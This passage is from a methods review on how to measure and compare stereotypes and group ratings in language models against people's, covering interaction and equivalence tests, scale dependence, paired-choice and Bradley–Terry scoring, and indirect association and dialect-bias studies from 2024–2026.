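In the first section's invented example with remainders, the four uplifts are 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. If each has a standard error of 0.10, Q is 20, far above the 5 percent threshold of 7.8 for four groups. If each has a standard error of 0.20, Q is 5 and the unevenness could be chance. Q calculated from the uplifts tests for any departure from a uniform shift, including compression. To test for unevenness beyond compression, the researcher calculates Q from the remainders instead and lowers the threshold to 6.0, because fitting the slope uses one more degree of freedom.

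The result therefore depends on the standard error, which has to include variation from changes of wording as well as variation between runs. Suppose respondents and runs give a standard error of 0.10, and a change of wording typically shifts each group's rating by a further 0.17, in a direction that differs between groups. The standard error is then √(0.10² + 0.17²), or 0.20, and the result is no longer significant. The choice of trait words adds error in the same way. A mixed-effects regression estimates these sources of error together if the study includes several prompts and trait words.

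A general claim about protected groups must also account for which groups were chosen. If the survey contains three protected groups, the sample size for that claim is three, however many people rated them. Similarly, a claim about language models in general must account for which models were chosen. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had each of 29 models make 70,800 choices between job candidates in 177 occupations. They treated the occupations, not the individual choices, as the independent units. They then combined the models' results in a meta-analysis that allows the true effect to differ between models.

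### When the result depends on the scale

A difference in uplift can disappear when a researcher expresses the same ratings on another scale. Suppose people rate two groups 3.0 and 4.0, and a model rates them 4.0 and 4.6. The uplifts are 1.0 and 0.6. Now express each rating as a share of the distance from 1 to 5, and convert that share to odds:

| Group | People | Model | People's odds | Model's odds |
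|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Higher-rated | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3 | 9 |

The model triples the odds for both groups, so the shift is the same for both on a log-odds scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* credits Loftus (1978) and Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012) with the point that some interactions depend on the scale in this way. Switching to a latent scale doesn't settle the question because, as *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* notes, such an interaction still depends on whether there is a special reason to treat that scale as the right one.

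Suppose people rate one group above another and a model rates the two in the opposite order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that such a reversal remains under any transformation that keeps higher ratings higher. In Ostrow's thesis, people rate heterosexual people warmer than nonbinary people (3.24 versus 2.60), while Gemini rates nonbinary people warmer (3.50 versus 2.96). If sampling error does not explain this reversal, neither a uniform shift nor compression can account for it on any scale.

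The earlier finding that all three models rate men's competence lower than people do also counts against a uniform upward shift on any scale that people and the model share. But if people and the model use the numbers differently, their ratings may need different transformations, and then only a reversal in the order of the groups is still convincing evidence against a uniform shift.

### Arguing for a uniform shift

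A small or noisy study can produce a non-significant interaction even when some groups are raised more than others, so a non-significant result does not establish a uniform shift. An equivalence test requires evidence that the uplifts are similar. The researcher first chooses the largest difference in uplift that would not matter, such as 0.2 points, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the 90 percent confidence interval for each group's difference from the mean uplift must lie between −0.2 and +0.2.

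| Difference from mean uplift | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Close enough to uniform |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.20 to 0.30 | Undecided |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Uneven |

The estimate in the middle row is not significantly different from zero, but the true difference could still be 0.30. The researcher can call the shift uniform only if every group passes.

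The test needs a large sample. If respondents' centred ratings of a group have a standard deviation of 1, a study needs about 215 people to give a single group an 80 percent chance of passing when its uplift exactly equals the mean, even if the model's ratings contain no error. Researchers should also choose and justify the margin before they see the results. A margin of 0.2 is too generous if people's ratings of the groups differ by only 0.2.

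The same caution applies to comparing two tests. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that training affected stories about men and women differently when the prompt stated the person's gender, but mostly not when the model chose it. They note that this contrast alone does not show that the two settings differ, so they tested the difference directly. It was significant for the stories' sentiment (p < 0.001) but not for how favourably the stories portrayed the person (p = 0.97). The non-significant result does not prove that the settings are equivalent.

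### Does training raise protected groups selectively?

Recent studies give some evidence that assistant training helps women and racial minorities in particular, but little evidence that it raises ratings of protected groups in general. None of the studies below collects ratings of matched protected and unprotected groups from both people and models, with the models tested before and after training, so their evidence about group ratings is indirect.

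*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preference for stereotyped sentences changed little after the earliest stages of training. The study examined over 780 saved versions of models and measured how often each assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, for example to a sentence calling Italians lazy than to one calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, most of this preference formed in the first 7 percent of pre-training, and later training, including assistant training, changed it only slightly. However, a model's answers to direct questions may become kinder even while the probabilities it assigns to sentences stay the same.

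Gadhia and colleagues found that assistant training affected stories about men and women unequally. They had the base version of OLMo 3 7B and versions from three successive stages of assistant training write stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, training made the stories less favourable, but the drop was smaller for women than for men. The prompts for the chat-tuned versions included instructions to mention the worker's challenges, which may explain the overall drop. Those instructions were the same for both genders, so they are less likely to explain the difference.

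When the prompt left gender open, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times the base model's at the three stages. Occupational stereotypes persisted, with secretaries far more likely than carpenters to be women. The change in percentage points depends on the starting share. At the final stage, an occupation with 50 percent women in the base model's stories would rise to 76 percent, and one with 2 percent would rise to 6 percent. The regression assumes the same multiplier for every occupation, so it does not test whether the shift was uniform. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) similarly reports that recent models wrote about more women overall but still ranked occupations much as human stereotypes do.

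*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' decisions about individuals by changing details such as names and pronouns in job, loan and university applications. It looked for effects that the models' written reasoning did not mention. All 22 significant gender effects favoured women, and all 21 for race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Most were between 2 and 6 percentage points. The 43 effects are not all independent, because several come from different versions of the same test. The study also did not test base models, so it cannot show whether assistant training caused the effects.

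Wang and colleagues compared ten chat-tuned models with their base versions. Chat tuning increased the advantage of female and Black candidates over otherwise identical male and White ones, but also increased the penalty for disabled candidates. The table shows logarithms of selection ratios, so +0.10 means a group was selected about 10 percent more often. Its last three columns compare all 20 chat-tuned models with human employers in earlier experiments.

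| Candidate | Change from training | Effect multiplied by | Employers | Chat-tuned models | Models minus employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.101 | 5.0 | +0.040 | +0.123 | +0.083 |
| Black | +0.077 | 5.1 | −0.379 | +0.088 | +0.467 |
| Disabled | −0.053 | 2.5 | −0.530 | −0.060 | +0.470 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as unequal treatment of marginalised groups and suggest that it comes from the training data. In the safety portion of OLMo 3's data, content advocating equality was 34 percent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 percent less common for disability than for race.

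Part of the change may have occurred because training made the models' choices less random, which would enlarge every effect. The base models chose almost at random, and training also multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. The penalty for disability grew too, but by less than those weights. The effects for female and Black candidates grew only slightly more than those weights, so only a small part of their gain appears specific to these groups.

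Relative to employers, the models raise Black and disabled candidates by almost the same amount, and both far more than women, whom employers already slightly favoured. Compression would produce this pattern. But the employers were deciding whether to respond to applications, whereas the models had to choose one of two candidates. The human figures also vary between studies. Using those from two other experiments that Wang and colleagues cite would make the differences about 0.18 for Black candidates and 0.24 for disabled ones.

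Abramski and colleagues compared word associations in people and three models, and their results varied between protected groups, as the StereoTales results did between attributes. The words that all three models associated with "muslim" were more positive than those people chose, while the words for "buddhist" were less positive. Compression could explain both differences, because people's associations were negative for "muslim" and positive for "buddhist". "African" was the most negative ethnic term for both models and people, so any correction did not apply equally to every stigmatised group.

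Effects can differ within one model family. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity resembled its response to an expert user. Gemma 2 2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

Selective refusals could contribute to this unevenness. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that models refused to link Chamars, a stigmatised Indian caste, with "polluted" 8.7 percent of the time, but refused to link Brahmins, a high-status caste, with "pure" only 1.0 percent of the time. For social class and language, refusal rates for negative and positive associations differed by no more than one percentage point. If a model would otherwise give two groups the same average rating of 3.0, but refuses 8.7 percent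 of the prompts about one group, all of which it would have answered with a 1, leaving out the refusals raises that group's average to 3.19. The other group's average stays at 3.0 if the model answers every prompt about it.

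## Comparing groups by paired choice and other questions without a rating level

A researcher who only wants to know how groups compare can ask a model to choose between two of them, for example which one society sees as warmer. The answer contains no rating, so there is no rating level to correct. If a model adds the same amount s to its view of every group, it chooses A over B when:

view of A + s > view of B + s

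In a paired choice, a shift s that raises both groups' ratings equally cancels out, whether it comes from a favourable view of all groups or from a habit of giving high numbers. Favour towards one particular group does not cancel, so choices can still reveal it. A paired choice can also separate two groups that would both get a 5 on a rating scale.

Paired choices do not measure how favorably a model rates each group. A model that rates every group low can make the same choices as one that rates every group high, so paired choices cannot show that a model rates a group more favorably than people do.

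### From choices to scores

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a group wins. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players or products from paired comparisons, instead gives each group a score such that:

odds of choosing A over B = e^(score of A − score of B)

Suppose a model compares groups A, B and C in pairs, 40 times for each pair. It picks A over B 30 times, B over C 28 times and A over C 35 times.

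| Group | Wins out of 80 | Win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 81% | 1.01 |
| B | 38 | 48% | −0.08 |
| C | 17 | 21% | −0.93 |

The odds are 3 for A over B and 2.33 for B over C. Bradley–Terry predicts odds of 3 × 2.33 = 7 for A over C, which matches A's 35 wins and 5 losses against C. Real choices rarely fit exactly, so software estimates the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A poor fit can mean that the choices run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no single score per group describes them.

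When every pair of groups is compared equally often, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores put the groups in the same order. When some pairs are never compared, Bradley–Terry scores are safer, because a group can have a high win rate just from being compared with groups that are rarely chosen. Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, since adding 5 to every group's score would predict the same choices.

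Neither method measures the size of a preference on its own, because both depend on how consistently the model chooses:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / noise))

With a gap of 0.2, the model picks A 55 percent of the time when the noise is 1 and 98 percent of the time when the noise is 0.05. If a group wins every comparison, Bradley–Terry has no finite score for it.

Win rates also mean different things for people and models. Suppose 60 percent of respondents think society sees A as warmer than B. A model that correctly reports the majority answer will pick A on every run, and its 100 percent win rate will look like an exaggerated preference. The order of the groups is therefore safer to compare than the size of the win rates.

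### Ratings and choices for 34 Chinese regions

Di and colleagues collected both ratings and choices from the same six models. The models rated residents of each region from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four competence traits (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). They then chose between two people who differed only in their home region, in nine tasks:

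- **Education:** who would do better as an undergraduate, who had more research potential, and who should get a place on an international exchange.
- **Work:** who was more likely to have a job of low, middle or high prestige.
- **Social life:** whom to choose as a romantic partner, as a project partner, and as the more trustworthy person to handle an important matter.

The design covered all 561 pairs of regions in both orders, with 10,098 questions per model. The prompts required the model to select one person even if the two seemed equal.

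The 48 mean ratings, one for each model on each trait, ranged from 3.19 to 4.17, all above the midpoint of 3. This alone is not evidence of positivity bias, because the prompt defined 3 as "fits the impression moderately", which is not a neutral point, and the study had no human raters. The table averages each model's results over the eight traits and the nine tasks.

| Model | Mean rating | Spread of ratings | Spread of win rates |
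|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.65 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.52 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3.75 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.74 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.56 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

GLM-5.2 separated the regions most in its ratings and least in its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 separated them least in its ratings, but it and Qwen3.7-Plus separated the regions most in their choices. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won all its comparisons and another won none.

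The models largely agreed on how to rank the regions. Rank correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.88 for competence ratings and 0.76 for warmth ratings. For choices, they averaged 0.85 in work, 0.74 in social life and 0.60 in education, where GLM-5.2 differed from the rest. Across the 31 mainland regions, those with larger economies tended to get higher competence ratings (an average correlation of 0.81) and to be chosen more often in the work comparisons (0.76), but to get slightly lower warmth ratings (−0.33). In all six models, regions with higher competence ratings tended to get lower warmth ratings, much like the mixed stereotypes that Fiske and colleagues found in people.

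A forced choice can turn a trivial preference into a win rate of 100 percent, so Claude's results do not establish that its mild ratings hid strong regional preferences. A model that always followed one fixed order of the 34 regions would have win rates running evenly from 0 to 100 percent, with a spread of 0.30, however slightly it preferred each region to the next. That is the maximum possible spread, and all six models came close to it. Claude's spread was the highest, but only by about 0.02 over the lowest model's, and it reflects how consistently Claude ordered the regions, not how strongly it preferred some to others.

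The tasks were also about decisions rather than traits. The trust task comes closest to a trait that the models had rated, yet GPT-5.4's win rates in it correlate at only −0.11 with its trustworthiness ratings, compared with 0.73 for its capability ratings. Beijing shares the lowest trustworthiness rating, 3.0, but has the highest win rate, 97 percent. GPT-5.4 apparently treated the question of whom to trust with an important matter as a question about ability. A win is not always favorable either, since one task was to choose who was more likely to be a cleaner, a courier or a security guard.

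The contrast between ratings and choices therefore does not prove that the ratings hid large differences. A trivial preference can still have large effects if a model applies it every time. When Qwen3.7-Plus compared pairs of students on undergraduate potential, the student from Xizang (Tibet) lost to students from all 33 other regions, although the prompt described the students in each pair as identical in every other way. Someone who used the model to break ties would never pick the student from Xizang.

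### Asking the same question in both formats

A fair test of whether ratings hide differences changes only the format and keeps the trait, groups and wording the same. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converts existing bias tests so that each can be run with or without a comparison. For example, a model either answers yes or no to whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, or chooses between Mary and James.

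In one of these tests, which offers people some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman 77 percentage points more often than the man. When asked about one person at a time, it answered yes equally often for both. Across the ten main models, the difference in choices ranged from 3 to 77 points. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, paired choices and yes-or-no questions no longer differed significantly. Yes-or-no questions also have a ceiling, because they cannot reveal a preference between candidates if the model approves all of them.

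In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) compared separate ratings with side-by-side ratings. Three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits from 1 to 5, and could give both tweets in a pair the same score. The tweets in each pair expressed the same intent, one in African American Vernacular English and the other in Standard American English. The gaps between dialects mostly grew when the models saw both tweets together. In DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference rose by 52 percent on average.

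Presenting two options together can therefore widen the gap between them even when the model is free to treat them as equal. The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show which format brings a model's answers closer to people's.

#### A "no difference" option

Adding a "no difference" answer lets a model avoid expressing a trivial preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models with a neutral option made fewer definite choices, but those choices were still lopsided. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that bias shrank when models could choose both people or neither, but remained significant on almost every dimension.

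When a model answers "no difference" for most pairs, a strong preference among the remaining pairs can still be a small effect overall. Suppose a model answers "no difference" for 950 of 1,000 pairs, picks A in 40 and picks B in 10. It picks A in 80 percent of its definite choices, but A's lead over B is only 30 pairs, or 3 percent of the total. Researchers should report both percentages. They also cannot assume that "no difference" is the model's real estimate, because it may be a cautious answer that works like a refusal.

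#### Both orders and repeated runs

Some models favour whichever option comes first. If each pair is presented in both orders and the two answers count equally, a model that always picks the first option gives every group a win rate of 50 percent, so this order bias creates no false ranking.

The scores for the Chinese regions suggest that this safeguard may not have worked as intended. Each region had 66 comparisons per task, but all 306 of GPT-5.4's published win rates are multiples of 1/33, as if each pair had produced a single outcome. Qwen3.7-Plus's win rates for project partners also closely follow the order of the study's list of regions, from Beijing at 97 percent to Taiwan at 3 percent, with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4. A tendency to choose the first-named person would create this pattern if the scores counted only one order. There may be another explanation,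 but separate results for each order would show whether this one is correct.

Repeated runs show how often a model changes its choice. As with ratings, they should include reworded prompts. If a model chooses group A over group B in all 50 runs of one prompt but in only half of 20 rewordings, the preference depends on the wording.

### Rankings and best–worst choices

Paired choices become expensive with many groups, since ten groups make 45 pairs and 100 groups make 4,950. A ranking of ten groups settles all 45 pairs in one answer. In a best–worst choice, the model sees a few groups at a time and names the highest and the lowest. With four groups, this settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the order of the middle two open. A simple score is:

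score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A group that appears in 20 sets, comes out best in 12 and worst in 3, scores 0.45.

Rankings and best–worst choices remove a shared shift for the same reason paired choices do, and they also lose the overall rating level. They give little information about the distances between groups, because a group can rank first by a wide or narrow margin. A single ranking cannot show circular preferences, since it puts the groups in one order. Researchers should shuffle the groups between runs, because a long list gives a model more chances to follow the order in the prompt.

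Adding a reference option can recover some information about the level. If the list includes "an average person", the ranking shows which groups the model places above that person and which below. But the reference has the same weakness as an anchoring vignette, because the model may judge named groups more leniently than it judges the reference.

### Units that mean the same for every group

The social psychologist Monica Biernat found that when people rate others on subjective scales, they use different standards for different groups, an effect she calls shifting standards. Someone may call a 178-centimetre woman tall and a man of the same height average, but give the same figure for both when judging in centimetres. Similarly, "very capable" may mean very capable for a member of the person's group.

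Shifting standards can hide a stereotype. If a rater expects less of one group and also lowers the standard for it, that group and another may both get a 4. If people do this and a model does not, the model's ratings will be more spread out than people's, even if the underlying stereotype is the same. If only the model shifts its standards, its ratings will look compressed.

Common units avoid much of this problem. Instead of rating how educated a group is, people and the model can estimate the percentage of its members who have a degree. Unlike a paired choice, a percentage keeps the level, so a shift shared by all groups does not cancel out. If the model's estimates are 10 percentage points higher than people's for every group, that difference has a clear meaning, and official statistics can show whose estimates are closer.

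No such statistics exist for warmth. Researchers can ask what percentage of a group is warm, but the answer still depends on how warm a person has to be to count, and that standard may vary between groups. Asking about a more concrete behaviour, such as what percentage would return a lost wallet, leaves less room for the standard to shift. But the question is also narrower, so the answers may no longer measure the same trait as the original rating.

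### Indirect association tests

Indirect tests never ask for an opinion about a group. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave models a list of words and told them to write one of two names or groups after each. In a test about gender and careers, the choices might be Ben and Julia, and the list would mix words for work with words for family. In the version that Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe, the score is:

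score = share of work words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If Ben gets 6 of 7 work words and Julia gets 5 of 7 family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. If Julia gets every word, the score is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A general preference for one name therefore cancels out, and the score measures only which words go with which name.

Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. In one word test, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". It had seemed almost free of bias on existing tests, correctly answering that there was not enough information for 98 percent of ambiguous questions about social groups.

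The idea comes from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Bai and colleagues warn against directly comparing people's scores with models' scores, because people's come from reaction times and models' come from word choices. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* applied the reaction-time test to people and the word test to models. Both people and models linked Straattaal with a migration background, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. Such results can show that people and models have associations in the same direction, but not whose are stronger. Abramski and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same measure for both. They link each word to the words it brings to mind, then simulate how far activation spreads from one word to another.

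The word test still finds bias in newer models, but the result can depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones averaged scores over 15 stereotypes:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning did not reduce similar associations for words unrelated to social groups, so it may give the models more opportunity to detect and avoid stereotypes. The first row compares two different models, so other differences between them may contribute to the result. But step-by-step reasoning made bias stronger in the forced choices that Marcuzzi and colleagues studied. Because the results of an indirect test can change with the reasoning setting, they are not a fixed measure of what a model associates with a group, and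 researchers need to report that setting.

Direct and indirect answers also differ for other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports no bias in models' answers to direct questions, but in the word test the models in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues used texts in place of group names. They showed 12 models texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans were all positive, while the five most strongly linked to the dialect were all negative. The first set was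 more favourable than the adjectives in any of the human studies, which began in 1933, and the second set was less favourable than in any of them.

A model can therefore rate a group highly when asked directly but judge it unfavourably when it only infers the group. The comparison with people is less secure for the dialect than for the named group, because the human studies asked openly about African Americans. People might also have given harsher answers if they had judged the same texts. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and texts with errors, and found that a general dislike of nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the result.

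Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American Vernacular English lower for professional tone (by 0.77 on average) and for how educated the writer seemed (by 0.69). The average gap was 0.31 for whether they would hire the writer and 0.18 for intelligence, on which 16 of the 19 models gave lower ratings. Models may judge tone partly by how informal the text is. The smaller gaps for intelligence and hiring are closer to what a rating of a social group measures.
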